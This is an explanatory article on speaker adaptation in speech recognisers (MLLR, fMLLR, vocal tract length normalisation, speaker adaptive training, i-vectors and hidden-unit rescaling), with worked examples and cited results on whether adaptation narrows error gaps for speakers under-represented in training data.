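# Speaker adaptation in speech recognition and whether it compensates for speakers under-represented in training data

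## What is speaker adaptation, and why might it help speakers the training data neglect?

Speaker adaptation adjusts a speech recogniser, a program that turns recorded speech into text, to one person's voice. Developers normally train a recogniser on recordings of many people and then run it on people whose voices were not among them. A recogniser used without any adjustment to the person speaking is called speaker-independent. Benzeghiba, De Mori and colleagues (2007), in *Automatic speech recognition and speech variability*, cite experiments from 1989 to 1991 in which speaker-independent systems made two to three times as many errors as systems trained on the speaker's own voice. Adaptation aims to remove some of these extra errors using a few seconds or minutes of the person's speech.

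Training recordings do not cover everyone equally. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, lists the groups that standard collections under-represent: women in broadcast and web recordings, children and older people, speakers of African American English, and people with a stutter, Parkinson's disease or dysarthria (weak or poorly controlled speech muscles). Recognisers often make more errors on such speakers. If adaptation can bring any voice closer to what the model already handles well, it might partly compensate for their under-representation without anyone having to collect more data.

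### From sound to text

A recogniser first cuts the sound into short overlapping frames. *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition* (Gales and Young, 2007) describes a design in which a new frame starts every 10 milliseconds and covers about 25 milliseconds of sound. For each frame, the program measures the energy in a set of frequency bands, spaced to approximate the response of the human ear, and condenses the result into a list of about 40 numbers called a feature vector. One second of speech becomes 100 feature vectors. Neural recognisers still start a new frame every 10 milliseconds but often use the band energies directly, commonly 80 or 128 per frame.

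The acoustic model is the part that scores how well a stretch of these vectors matches each speech sound, or phone. English has about 40 phones; "bat" consists of three. A pronunciation dictionary lists the phones of every word, and a language model, estimated from large amounts of text, scores how probable a sequence of words is regardless of the sound. The recogniser then searches for the word sequence w that gives the highest product of the two scores:

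ŵ = argmax p(Y | w) · P(w)

Here Y stands for the feature vectors, p(Y | w) comes from the acoustic model, and P(w) comes from the language model. The system can still recognize a word whose vowel the acoustic model scores badly if no other word fits the sentence. Speaker adaptation mainly adjusts p(Y | w), because a different voice changes how a sentence sounds but not its words.

Research on adaptation spans three generations of recogniser. The dominant type in the 1990s and 2000s combined hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures. A hidden Markov model represents each phone as a short chain of states, usually three, and a Gaussian mixture (a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions) describes which feature vectors are likely in each state. Hybrid systems keep the chain of states but use a neural network to score them, and by 2012 they had overtaken the Gaussian systems. End-to-end models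 replace the separate parts with one network that maps sound directly to letters or fragments of words. *Adaptation Algorithms for Neural Network-Based Speech Recognition* (Bell, Fainberg and colleagues, 2020) dates the trend towards these models from 2015. Whisper, which OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio, is an end-to-end model. It has no separate acoustic model, but its encoder, the layers that process the sound, does a similar job.

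The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER), which is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words in a correct reference transcript. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give an example from a telephone call with six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion against a 13-word reference, for a WER of 10/13, or 76.9%. Because insertions count, WER can exceed 100%.

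Error rates vary widely with the material. Jurafsky and Martin report that good systems from about 2023 and 2024 had error rates of 1.4% on cleanly recorded audiobooks, 5.8% on telephone conversations between strangers, 16.2% on interviews with speakers of African American English, and 25.5% on dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. These sets differ in speaking style and recording quality as well as speakers, so the difference between any two error rates does not measure the effect of dialect.

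### What differs between voices

The most obvious physical difference between speakers is the length of the vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips. It behaves like a tube whose resonances largely determine which vowel a listener hears. The resonant frequencies are inversely proportional to the tube's length, so a tract that is 15% shorter has resonances about 18% higher. Women's vocal tracts are on average shorter than men's, and children's are shorter still, so the same vowel falls in a different region of the feature space. However, the relative positions of the resonances stay fairly constant across speakers, which makes this difference a good candidate for correction.

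Standard features mostly discard pitch, which limits its effect on recognition. High pitch still causes trouble, because the harmonics of a voice such as a child's are so widely spaced that they give only a coarse picture of its resonances.

Accent also moves speech within the feature space. In a statistical analysis that Benzeghiba and colleagues cite, the largest component of variation between speakers corresponded to gender and the next largest to accent. They also distinguish regional from foreign accents, a difference that matters for adaptation. With a regional accent, large groups of native speakers shift their sounds in the same way, and the sounds remain about as distinct from one another as before. A foreign accent is less regular and depends on the speaker's first language and proficiency. Speakers may replace an unfamiliar phone with the nearest one they know, or add and omit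 sounds.

Speaking style and speed vary within one person as well as between people. In a 1996 experiment on telephone conversations, a recogniser built with methods for read speech made twice as many errors on the original conversations as on a version that people read aloud. Fast speech usually raises the error rate too, partly because speakers shorten or drop sounds. The microphone and the room also affect the features. An adjustment estimated from a single recording corrects for the voice and the equipment together, and it is hard to separate the two afterwards. This problem affects some groups more than others because, as Lin and colleagues point out, recordings of marginalised speakers come disproportionately from poor equipment and echoing rooms.

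### Why a speaker-independent model fits some voices better

The effect of unequal training data is easiest to see in the simplest acoustic model, with one Gaussian for each state. Training sets the centre of that Gaussian to the average of all the feature vectors that belong to the state. Suppose two groups of speakers, A and B, pronounce a vowel with average feature vectors μ_A and μ_B, and that group A supplies a share p of the training frames. The centre then lies at

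μ = p·μ_A + (1 − p)·μ_B

If group A supplies a fraction p of the training speech and group B supplies the rest, the overall average vowel lies between the two groups' averages. Its distance from A's average is (1 − p) times the distance between the groups' averages, and its distance from B's is p times that distance. If A supplies three quarters of the speech, B's average vowel is three times as far from the overall average as A's.

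Real systems are more flexible than this because they use a mixture of many Gaussians per state. Some of these can fit group B's pronunciation, though they are estimated from fewer frames. Gales and Young describe a further problem that affects all speakers: a model trained directly on many speakers must "waste" parameters on differences between people when its purpose is to tell words apart. In neural networks, standard training minimises the average error over all examples, so the majority group, which has more examples, contributes most of each update.

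The amount of training data is only part of the explanation. Benzeghiba and colleagues put the WER for children at two to five times that for adults on systems of the early 2000s and before, and most of the studies they reviewed attributed the gap to a shortage of children's recordings. But children under ten also vary more than adults in the length of their vowels and the position of their resonances, so their speech may be harder to recognise even with equal amounts of training data.

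### Adjusting the recogniser to one person

Engineers can adapt a recogniser to a speaker in several ways. One is to transform the speaker's feature vectors before they reach the model; fMLLR, a standard method in broadcast transcription, does this with one linear transform per speaker. Another is to change some of the model's parameters. A third is to leave the features unchanged and give the network an additional input called a speaker embedding, a short vector that summarises the voice. All three require some speech from the speaker, called adaptation data.

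In supervised adaptation, the system has a correct transcript of this speech. In early dictation products, for example, a new user read out a text that the program already had, and the program adjusted itself to the recording. Unsupervised adaptation has no such transcript, so it commonly takes two passes. A speaker-independent model first transcribes the recording. The system then estimates the adjustment as if that transcript were correct, and the adjusted recogniser transcribes the recording again. Some speaker embeddings need no transcript at all, because the system computes them from the sound alone.

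Bell and colleagues observe that correct transcripts are rarely available, so adaptation is usually unsupervised. Guests on a radio programme, for example, are not asked to read a prepared text first. The system must also work out which parts of a recording come from the same person, a task called diarization. A diarization error mixes two people's speech in one set of adaptation data or splits one person's speech into two smaller sets.

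A developer can also adapt a model to a group by pooling recordings from many people who share an accent, an age group or a medical condition, and estimating one adjustment for all of them. Pooling provides far more data than adaptation to an individual, so it can support a larger change to the model. However, someone must collect speech from the neglected group, which adaptation to an individual was meant to avoid.

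### Two amounts of data that are easy to confuse

"Too little data" can mean too little speech from a group in the training set, such as too few hours of women's voices, or too little speech from one speaker when the system runs. The amount of training speech from a group is fixed before the recogniser transcribes anything, and is the same for every member of the group who later uses it. The amount available from one speaker varies by person and recording, and can be large even if the training set barely contains that speaker's group.

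A speaker from an under-represented group may still provide a lot of adaptation data. For example, a woman from such a group who presents an hour-long radio programme may provide twenty minutes of speech, while a man from a well-represented group who answers one question in the street provides five seconds. The recogniser was trained on more speech from the man's group but has more data for adapting to the woman, so it is not obvious which of them it will transcribe better.

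The effects of the two amounts can also be hard to separate. *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance* (Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier, 2019) examined French broadcasts in which women made up 33% of the speakers in the training data and 23% of the speech time. The speech recognition system adapted to each speaker, and it had a significant gender gap only among people who spoke rarely and briefly. The paper suggests that the amount of data per speaker could explain this.

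### The case for hope and the case for doubt

Gales and Young note that there will always be new speakers whom a recogniser's training data represent poorly, as well as new acoustic environments. They write, "The solution to these problems is adaptation." The idea is attractive because a model trained mostly on men already represents every phone that a woman uses, even if her voice fits those representations poorly. If the mismatch is mostly a regular shift, a modest number of parameters can correct it, and the system can estimate them from her speech alone, however few women the training set contained. Voices that start far from the model also have more to gain than voices that already fit. On this view, adaptation should reduce everyone's errors and reduce them most for neglected speakers, so that an imbalance in the training data would matter less.

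Some recent evidence suggests that adaptation can help speakers the training data neglect. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation to Speakers* (2025) gave a language model that accepts speech a few example recordings with their transcripts before the recording it had to transcribe. Four to six examples from the same speaker lowered WER by about 20% of its starting value. The gains came fastest in the first 25 to 30 seconds of speech, and they helped to narrow the gap between other varieties of English and the well-resourced US variety. But this is supervised adaptation, which relies on correct transcripts of the examples, and a broadcast system has none.

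Adaptation may do little for neglected speakers if the system has little of their speech to adapt to. According to Bell and colleagues, adapting to a single utterance usually improves recognition less than adapting to everything a speaker says, so people who speak briefly get less help whatever group they belong to. If members of a neglected group tend to speak briefly in the recordings, adaptation will help them less than it helps the speakers the training data already favours. Diarization, which identifies who spoke when, can make this worse. Lin and colleagues warn that its assumptions about turns and pauses suit typical adult conversation, and that systems merge or drop children's voices.

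Unsupervised adaptation can also be circular, because the first transcript comes from the unadapted model, which is least accurate for the speakers who most need adjustment. If that transcript is mostly wrong, the system may fit the speaker's sounds to the wrong phones. Some differences are also not regular shifts. Moving the features cannot restore a consonant that the speaker left out, or help with a child's grammar or a dialect's syntax, which the language model may score as improbable. For children, Lin and colleagues cite a 2025 study of test-time adaptation, which updates a trained recogniser on the unlabelled audio it is transcribing. It produced small reductions in WER that varied from child to child, and some children's error rates rose.

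The effect of a poor first transcript seems to depend on the method. Bell and colleagues found some evidence that the transcript's quality makes little difference when the adjustment has few parameters, provided that the transcript comes from the corresponding speaker-independent model. A few wrong words have little effect on a transform estimated jointly from hundreds of frames. Methods that retrain parts of a neural network with its ordinary training objective are much more sensitive to errors in the transcript, because they can learn them. A neglected speaker might therefore do best with a small adjustment, which tolerates a bad transcript but may be too limited to adapt the model fully to that speaker's voice.

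## How does a broadcast transcription system adapt to a speaker without a transcript?

A news programme comes without a correct transcript, so the classical system adapts in two passes. It first produces a draft transcript and uses it to estimate the adjustments, then transcribes the programme again with those adjustments applied. Research groups developed this method for Gaussian systems in the 1990s and later applied much of it to hybrid systems.

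Take a half-hour radio news programme. A presenter speaks for twelve minutes, a correspondent reports by telephone for two, and a passer-by answers one question in six seconds. Other reports, interviews and music fill the rest. The programme goes through six steps:

| Step | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Segmentation | The whole recording | Stretches of speech with one voice and one kind of sound (studio, telephone, music behind the voice) |
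| Diarization | The segments | A speaker label for each segment |
| Normalisation | Feature vectors and speaker labels | Features with the same average and spread for every speaker |
| First pass | Normalised features and a speaker-independent model | A draft transcript, with the speech sound that belongs to each frame |
| Estimation | The draft, the features and the labels | One transform per speaker |
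| Second pass | The features, the transforms and the acoustic model | The final transcript |

### From one recording to a list of speakers

*Broadcast News Transcription Using HTK*, by Woodland, Gales and colleagues, describes a system that Cambridge University entered in a 1996 evaluation run by DARPA, the US defence department's research agency. The test used four half-hour American news programmes, two from television and two from radio. The organisers had already cut them into segments, each with one speaker and one kind of sound, that lasted from under a second to several minutes. The Cambridge system cut the long segments again because its later steps worked best on pieces of 30 seconds or less. It chose where to cut by making a preliminary transcription and finding silences and probable sentence ends.

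The system had no labels showing which segments came from the same speaker. It therefore summarised each segment by the average and variance of its feature vectors and repeatedly merged similar segments until every group contained enough speech to adapt to. It did this before normalising the features because normalisation removes much of the difference in averages that the grouping relies on.

Under this rule, a group may contain more than one speaker. Six seconds of speech from a passer-by may be too little to form a group, so the system puts him with whoever sounds most like him. The rule ensures that every transform has enough data, but people who speak briefly are the most likely to share a transform with someone else.

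In Kaldi, a widely used open-source toolkit for speech recognition, this step produces a plain text file in which each line pairs an utterance with a speaker label. The programs that estimate and apply transforms use these labels without checking them, so an error in the file carries through to the final transcript.

### Normalisation and the first pass

The simplest adjustment uses the labels but needs no transcript. For each speaker s and each number in the feature vector, the system computes the average m and the standard deviation σ over all of that speaker's frames, and replaces every value x by

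x' = (x − m_s) / σ_s

This removes constant effects, such as a microphone that boosts certain frequencies. It works better on a person's whole speech than on single sentences, because the average over a short sentence also depends on which sounds it contains. Vaněk, Michálek and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparison of Adaptation Techniques and Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, measured the difference on TIMIT, a collection of short read sentences with eight test sentences per speaker. They subtracted only the average. A simple neural network got 19.4% of phones wrong without normalisation, 18.5% with the average taken over each speaker, and 19.4% with it taken over each sentence.

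The speaker-independent model then produces the draft. The next step also requires matching each frame to parts of the model, so the system aligns the draft with the audio and computes a weight γ_m(t) for every frame t and every Gaussian m in the model. This weight is the probability that Gaussian m accounts for frame t, given the draft. Kaldi's example script sets the weights of silent frames to zero because leaving them out can improve the estimate.

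### Moving the model: MLLR

Maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR) adapts the model and leaves the features alone. It replaces the mean μ_m of each Gaussian by

μ̂_m = A·μ_m + b

where the matrix A and the vector b are those that make the speaker's frames most probable. The method gets its strength from sharing. Young (2013), in *Statistical Modelling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)*, a review that describes systems of about 2000, gives typical sizes of 5,000 to 10,000 states with 10 to 32 Gaussians each. That makes at least 50,000 Gaussians, while a minute of speech has only 6,000 frames. Most Gaussians will match few of the speaker's frames or none, but one shared transform moves them all.

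The main alternative in the 1990s, maximum a posteriori (MAP) adaptation, shows what happens without sharing. It re-estimates each Gaussian separately, as a compromise between the old mean μ_0 and the speaker's own frames:

μ̂ = (τ·μ_0 + Σ_t γ(t)·x_t) / (τ + Σ_t γ(t))

The constant τ sets how much speech is needed to outweigh the old mean. A Gaussian with no frames keeps its old mean, so adaptation changes the model only for sounds the person has already made. Adjusting each sound separately is an advantage when there are hours of speech, but a minute of speech leaves most of the model unchanged.

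MLLR can also make somewhat finer adjustments when a speaker provides enough data. The system divides the Gaussians into classes and estimates a separate transform for each. Young describes a tree of such classes, which the system descends as far as the amount of data allows. The presenter of the example programme might get several transforms and the correspondent one.

### Moving the features: fMLLR

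Feature-space MLLR (fMLLR) leaves the model alone and moves the speaker's frames towards it:

x' = A·x + b

With 40 features per frame, A has 1,600 entries and b has 40, so each speaker needs 1,640 numbers. Ghoshal, Povey and colleagues (2010), in *A Novel Estimation of Feature-Space MLLR for Full-Covariance Models*, give the quantity that the estimate maximises. Leaving out terms that do not depend on the transform, it is

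Q(A, b) = Σ_t Σ_m γ_m(t) · [ log |det A| − ½ (A·x_t + b − μ_m)ᵀ C_m⁻¹ (A·x_t + b − μ_m) ]

C_m is the covariance of Gaussian m, which describes how widely its frames scatter. The second term in the brackets is the squared distance between the transformed frame and the Gaussian's mean, measured in units of that scatter. The weight γ_m(t) makes each frame count mainly towards the Gaussians that the draft assigns to it. Any change to A and b that raises Q also raises the likelihood of the speech, though Q is not quite that likelihood.

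A case with one feature and a shift only shows what the formula does. The model has two sounds, with means of 10 and 20 and equal variances. A new speaker produces them at 12 and 22. If A stays at 1, then log |det A| is zero, and the best b is the weighted average of the differences between the model's means and the speaker's frames. Suppose the speaker provides 300 frames of the first sound and 100 of the second:

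b = [300·(10 − 12) + 100·(20 − 22)] / 400 = −2

Subtracting 2 from every frame moves the speaker's sounds back to 10 and 20. This also corrects errors. Before the shift, a frame of the first sound at 16 was closer to 20 than to 10, so the model matched it to the second sound. After the shift, the frame is at 14, which is closer to 10. The same shift works for sounds missing from the sample. If the model has a third sound at 30 and the speaker produces it at 32, subtracting 2 moves it to 30.

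MLLR would solve this case by moving the two means to 12 and 22. This gives the same distances, so the two methods are equivalent for a pure shift. The estimate of b depends on the draft transcript. If the first pass assigns a frame at 16 to the wrong sound, that frame contributes a shift of +4 instead of −6 and pulls b upwards. The error matters most when there are few other frames.

### Why the determinant is there

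Without the term log |det A|, the method would damage the features. Suppose the scale A can vary too, and the speaker's frames scatter around 12 and 22 with a variance of 4, the same variance as the model's Gaussians around 10 and 20. The right transform is still A = 1 and b = −2. If the system only minimised the squared distances, with equally many frames of each sound, it would get A ≈ 0.86 and b ≈ 0.34, which moves the two averages to 10.7 and 19.3. The distances are smaller because the transform has squeezed all the frames together, which also makes the two sounds harder to tell apart.

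With a single Gaussian, setting A to zero and b to the mean would move every frame, even a cough, exactly onto the mean and give it a perfect score.

A Gaussian gives a density, or probability per unit of feature space. Shrinking the space packs the frames closer together without making them more probable. The determinant of A is the factor by which the transform scales volumes, and multiplying by it converts the density back to the original space. As A shrinks towards zero, log |det A| falls without limit, which prevents the collapse. In the example, adding this term brings the best values back to exactly A = 1 and b = −2.

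The same determinant term shows that fMLLR is equivalent to a change to the model. Moving the frames one way has the same effect as moving and reshaping all the Gaussians the other way. Gales (1997) treats fMLLR as a "constrained" transform of the model, in which the means and variances must use the same matrix, so many papers call it constrained MLLR. Once the transform has been estimated, the second pass can ignore the determinant if all Gaussians share that transform. As Bell and colleagues note, the determinant then adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change which words the system chooses.

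### How the estimate proceeds

For a pure shift, one formula gives the answer. For a full matrix there is none, because the determinant brings the inverse of A into the equations. The system has to approach the best transform in steps:

1. It starts with the transform that changes nothing, A = I and b = 0.
2. It goes through the speaker's frames once and adds up a few matrices: the total weight, the products of frames with the means they belong to, and the products of frames with themselves.
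3. It improves A and b using only these sums. The standard method solves for one row of the transform at a time while holding the others fixed. Ghoshal and colleagues instead change the whole matrix in the direction that raises Q fastest, check that Q has not fallen, and repeat this about five times.
4. It can then apply the transform, compute new weights γ_m(t) from the adapted features, and return to step 2 with the current transform as the starting point.

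If time allows, a system can also make a new transcript between rounds and use it for the next estimate. The Cambridge team had planned further passes of this kind for the 1996 evaluation but ran out of time.

Developers usually set a minimum amount of speech for adaptation. Kaldi's example script requires 500 frames, or five seconds, after removing silence. In an experiment on radio programmes from 1995, Woodland and colleagues did not adapt to any stretch of one speaker shorter than ten seconds. The passer-by with six seconds of speech would have had a transform under Kaldi's rule but not under Woodland's.

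### One number per speaker: vocal tract length normalisation

A short sample contains too little speech to estimate most of the 1,640 numbers. Vocal tract length normalisation (VTLN) corrects for only one difference between speakers, the length of the vocal tract, by stretching or compressing the frequency axis by a single factor before computing the features. The system tries a range of factors and keeps the one that makes the draft transcript fit the sound best.

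Kaldi implements this as a restricted fMLLR. It prepares 31 matrices in advance, one for each factor from 0.85 to 1.15 in steps of 0.01. For a new speaker it takes each matrix in turn, computes the best shift b to go with it, and keeps the pair with the highest Q. In effect, VTLN chooses A from a short list where fMLLR estimates all of it. (The shift adds some freedom, because it also does the work of subtracting the speaker's average.)

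The determinant matters here too, because it is largest for a factor of 1 and so penalizes extreme factors. Kaldi's developers found that ignoring it sometimes improved recognition. With certain kinds of features, though, ignoring it made the results much worse and produced very odd factors, so their scripts keep it.

A single factor suits the differences in vocal tract length between men, women and children, but it can do very little about an accent in which only some vowels shift.

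### Training a model that expects adapted speech

Speaker adaptive training applies the transforms during training as well as after it. Suppose two training speakers produce the first sound with means of 12 and 8, each with a variance of 4. A Gaussian trained on both has a mean of 10 and a variance of 8, because each speaker's distance from the common mean adds 2² = 4. Wider Gaussians overlap more, so the model confuses sounds more often.

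Anastasakos, McDonough and colleagues, in *A Compact Model for Speaker-Adaptive Training*, proposed in 1996 to estimate the transforms and the model together. The procedure alternates between them. It begins with an ordinary speaker-independent model and a transform for each training speaker that changes nothing. Holding the model fixed, it estimates each speaker's transform from that person's recordings. It then holds the transforms fixed and re-estimates the Gaussians, and goes back to the transforms. One or two rounds were typically enough. With fMLLR the second half of the loop is especially simple, as the new mean of each Gaussian is the weighted average of the transformed frames:

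μ_m = Σ_s Σ_t γ_m(t)·(A_s·x_t + b_s) / Σ_s Σ_t γ_m(t)

In the example, the two speakers receive shifts of −2 and +2, and the Gaussian ends up with a mean of 10 and a variance of only 4.

Such a model fits voices that a transform has already moved. Without a transform, a new speaker at 12 is still two units from the mean, but the Gaussian is now narrower and penalises that distance more. The model therefore needs adaptation in use as well as in training, although omitting it in use may do little harm in practice. Anastasakos and colleagues trained on 62 hours of read newspaper text from 284 speakers and tested on 20 others with a vocabulary of 20,000 words. Without adaptation, the new model had a WER of 12.81% and the ordinary one 12.77%. After supervised adaptation to about three minutes of each speaker's voice, the figures were 10.40% and 11.41%. The new model's advantage therefore depended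 entirely on the transforms.

A broadcast system that uses an adaptively trained model needs a transform for the speaker before it can produce a transcript, but it estimates that transform from a transcript. The usual solution is to keep two models. An ordinary model produces a draft transcript, which the system uses to estimate the transform, and the adaptively trained model then applies the transform in a second pass.

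Speaker adaptive training can also reduce the larger group's influence on the model's means. If speakers differed only by a shift that was the same for all sounds, the transforms would remove that influence entirely, and it would no longer matter how few women or Scots the training set contained. The transforms remove less of it when the differences vary from sound to sound. If a group pronounces only one vowel differently from the majority, a transform shared by all sounds has limited ability to move that vowel without also moving similar sounds, so the vowel's Gaussians stay closer to the majority's pronunciation.

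### What the second pass gained

On the 1996 programmes, the Cambridge system had a WER of 33.4% on its first, unadapted pass. A second pass with one MLLR transform per group reduced it to 31.1%, a relative reduction of 7%. With larger acoustic models and a stronger language model, WER was 30.3% without adaptation and 27.5% with it. Using several transforms per group gave no further improvement, with a WER of 27.7%.

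The gains had been much larger on the 1995 data, five episodes of the American business programme *Marketplace*. The acoustic models were trained entirely on newspaper sentences read aloud into good microphones, and adaptation cut the overall WER from 36.4% to 27.0%. WER fell from 26.7% to 22.3% for clean studio speech and from 58.5% to 36.5% for telephone speech, so the transforms were in large part correcting for the telephone line.

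The 1996 results bear directly on under-representation because the organisers marked clean, planned speech by non-native speakers separately. The broadcast training data held only 16 minutes of such speech, against 12 hours from native speakers, so the developers added some spontaneous non-native speech. With the larger models, adaptation lowered the non-native WER from 25.8% to 21.1% and the native WER from 20.7% to 19.0%, narrowing the gap from 5.1 percentage points to 2.1. This is consistent with adaptation compensating for missing training data, but the evidence is thin. Non-native speech of this kind made up only 1.5% of a two-hour test, which is less than two minutes, or around 300 words at a newsreader's pace. The improvement therefore amounts to about 14 fewer errors, and one or two speakers could account for it.

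### When diarization gets the speakers wrong

Merging two people under one label can cancel the adaptation each of them needs. Suppose the system merges the earlier speaker, who produces the two sounds at 12 and 22 and needs a shift of −2, with a second speaker who produces them at 8 and 18 and needs a shift of +2. If each supplies half the frames, the estimated shift is zero.

If the first speaker supplied three quarters of the frames, the shared shift is

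b = 0.75·(−2) + 0.25·(+2) = −1

The first speaker is now one unit from the model instead of two. The second, whose sounds move to 7 and 17, is three units away, which is worse than with no adaptation. When two speakers are merged, the transform mostly fits whoever talks more. If the system labels a woman's short answer as speech from the man interviewing her, the transform will mostly fit his voice, whatever the training data contained. Merging two similar voices does far less harm, and grouping by similarity, as the Cambridge system did, at least makes such mergers more likely.

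Splitting one person between two labels matters most for people who say little. Halving a presenter's twelve minutes of speech hardly affects adaptation, but splitting eight seconds can leave two samples of four seconds each. Povey and Yao, in *A Basis Representation of Constrained MLLR Transforms for Robust Adaptation*, report that fMLLR in its original form does not work well with less than about five seconds. Ghoshal and colleagues tested the extreme case, in which every utterance counts as a separate speaker, on recorded telephone conversations. In their largest system, WER was 49.4% without adaptation, 47.6% with one transform per speaker and 49.2% with one per utterance. Using one transform per utterance lost nearly the whole gain, but they recovered most of it, reaching 47.9%, by building each transform from 100 patterns learned in training instead of estimating every entry from scratch.

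Sometimes a system deliberately splits one speaker's speech into separate groups. If the presenter also appears in an item recorded on a noisy street, a single transform would be a compromise between the two settings. For this reason, Woodland and colleagues adapted separately to each combination of speaker and sound quality in their 1995 experiment.

That experiment relied on speaker labels supplied by the organisers, which is not unusual. *DNN Adaptation by Automatic Quality Estimation of ASR Hypotheses* (Falavigna, Matassoni and colleagues, 2016) discusses CHiME-3, a 2015 contest on noisy speech in which fMLLR gave significant improvements. The participants worked from manually checked segments and speaker labels, without automatic diarization. Published gains of this kind are closer to an upper limit than to what a newsroom would get from a raw recording.

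*Unspeech* (Milde and Biemann, 2018) tested how much speaker labels in the training data matter and whether automatic ones can replace them. Milde and Biemann trained the same recognisers on 211 hours of TED talks, using three ways of assigning speakers. The standard recipe treats each talk as one speaker, and the second version treated every utterance as a new speaker. For the third, they trained a network without any labels to tell whether two short stretches of sound came from nearby points in a recording, then grouped the utterances by its output. The labels affected the neural recogniser as well as the Gaussian one, because the neural recogniser took a speaker embedding as an additional input.

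| Speaker labels in training | Gaussian system, test WER | Neural system, test WER |
|---|---|---|
| One speaker per talk | 16.7% | 8.2% |
| One speaker per utterance | 19.2% | 9.0% |
| Automatic clusters | 16.4% | 8.2% |

Without speaker information, the Gaussian system made about 15% more errors and the neural one about 10% more. Using automatic clusters recovered the loss completely. The clusters were often more accurate than the original labels because they separated different people who spoke in the same talk. They also tended to split one person's speech where the background noise changed, but this did not visibly harm recognition.

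The size of this loss is uncertain. On a second set of talks, which the researchers used for development, removing the labels raised WER by only 1 to 3% in relative terms. Both sets are small, with 13 and 14 speakers. Clustering is also easier on TED talks than it would be on a radio debate with interruptions and six-second answers, because most talks have one person speaking at length into a good microphone.

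### Pipelines built on large pretrained models

All of these transforms depend on a model made of Gaussians, so engineers building hybrid systems trained a Gaussian system first, used it to estimate fMLLR transforms, and gave the transformed features to the neural network. In the TIMIT comparison by Vaněk and colleagues, fMLLR features gave every network its best result. The best network, a recurrent one, got 15.4% of phones wrong with fMLLR and 16.5% with per-speaker normalisation alone.

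A pretrained end-to-end model does not support this step. Whisper, for example, has no Gaussians or phone states from which to compute the weights γ_m(t). A developer could train a separate Gaussian system and estimate transforms from it, but Whisper would then receive features unlike those it was trained on. As released, Whisper processes audio in 30-second windows and accepts no speaker label. A pipeline built around it can still include diarization, but the labels show readers who said what and do not help the model adapt to the presenter's voice, even after eleven minutes of her speech.

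An archive that runs such a model unmodified therefore does without per-speaker adaptation, which was the reason for a second pass. The models' design does not show how many broadcasters and archives work this way in 2026, or how many still run hybrid systems with the older steps. Adaptation is still possible. According to Bell and colleagues, most methods that suit the acoustic model of a hybrid system can also adapt the encoder of an end-to-end one, but they change the network or give it an extra input.

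## How are neural recognisers adapted to a speaker?

Researchers have developed several ways to adapt a neural network directly, without the separate Gaussian model that fMLLR requires. The methods differ in what they estimate and in the information they need:

| Method | What it estimates | Transcript needed? | Speaker label needed? | Gradient steps? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker embedding | About 100 numbers per speaker | No | Yes, unless computed for each utterance | No |
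| Rescaling of hidden units (LHUC) | One scale per hidden unit | Yes, usually a first-pass draft | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty | Some or all of the network's weights | Yes, draft or correct | Yes | Yes |
| Low-rank update (LoRA) | Two thin matrices for each weight matrix it changes | Yes, usually correct | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy minimisation | A small share of the weights, for one utterance | No | No | Yes, about ten per utterance |
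| Examples in the prompt | Nothing | Yes, correct | Yes, to find examples of the same voice | No |

A gradient step is a small change to a network's weights in the direction that reduces some measure of error. Networks learn through these steps in training, and methods that also use them while transcribing need more time and memory.

### An extra input that summarises the voice

The best-known speaker embedding is the i-vector, short for identity vector. It starts from a background model, a Gaussian mixture trained on many people's speech without regard to which phones they were saying. Stacking the means of all its Gaussians gives one long vector, m_g. Fitting the same mixture to a single speaker would give a different vector, m_s. The method assumes that

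m_s = m_g + T·λ_s

The columns of the matrix T are directions in which voices typically differ, and all speakers share them. The i-vector λ_s records how far a speaker lies along each direction. A background model with 1,000 Gaussians and 40 features has 40,000 numbers in its means, but if T has 100 columns, the system estimates only 100 numbers for a new speaker. Developers estimate T in advance from a large set of recordings. If that set contains few voices of a particular kind, T may lack the directions needed to describe them well.

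The recogniser receives the i-vector together with every frame of sound. This has a simple effect on the first layer, which multiplies its input by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. W can be split into a part U that multiplies the sound features x and a part V that multiplies the embedding:

z = U·x + V·λ_s + b = U·x + (b + V·λ_s)

The term V·λ_s stays the same while the speaker talks, so it acts as a speaker-specific bias. In the earlier example, the model has two sounds at 10 and 20, and the speaker produces them at 12 and 22. A unit that distinguishes the sounds might compute z = x − 15, which is positive only for the second sound. If the embedding is a single number, 2, and V is −1, the unit computes z = x − 17. This moves the boundary to halfway between the speaker's two sounds, which has the same effect as subtracting 2 from every frame.

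The network has to learn V in training, from the embeddings of the training speakers, so a developer cannot simply attach i-vectors to a finished model such as Whisper. *Learning Hidden Unit Contributions for Unsupervised Acoustic Model Adaptation* (Swietojanski, Li and Renals, 2016) cites a 2013 experiment in which i-vectors of 100 numbers cut the WER on telephone conversations by a relative 10%. The reduction was 6% when the features had already been through fMLLR, so the two methods partly correct the same differences.

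Meng, Li and colleagues (2018) note in *Speaker-Invariant Training via Adversarial Learning* that i-vectors are less accurate for short recordings, and that computing them from a whole recording rules out live transcription. Some systems store the i-vectors of training speakers and blend those that suit the current voice, which avoids estimating a new vector from a few seconds of speech.

Newer embeddings, such as x-vectors, come from neural networks trained to tell speakers apart, but they have not consistently improved speech recognition. Bell and colleagues suggest that such a network learns to discard information about the microphone and the line because it must recognise the same person across recordings, whereas a speech recogniser could use that information.

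### Rescaling the hidden units

Each layer of a network consists of units that respond to patterns in their input. Learning hidden unit contributions (LHUC) leaves these patterns alone and changes how strongly each unit's output counts:

h' = r_s ⊙ h

Here h is the list of outputs from one layer, r_s is a list of scales for speaker s, and ⊙ multiplies each output by its scale. A common choice is r = 2 / (1 + e^(−a)), which keeps every scale between 0 and 2. Adaptation starts with every scale at 1, which leaves the network unchanged, and then adjusts the scales by gradient steps to fit the draft transcript.

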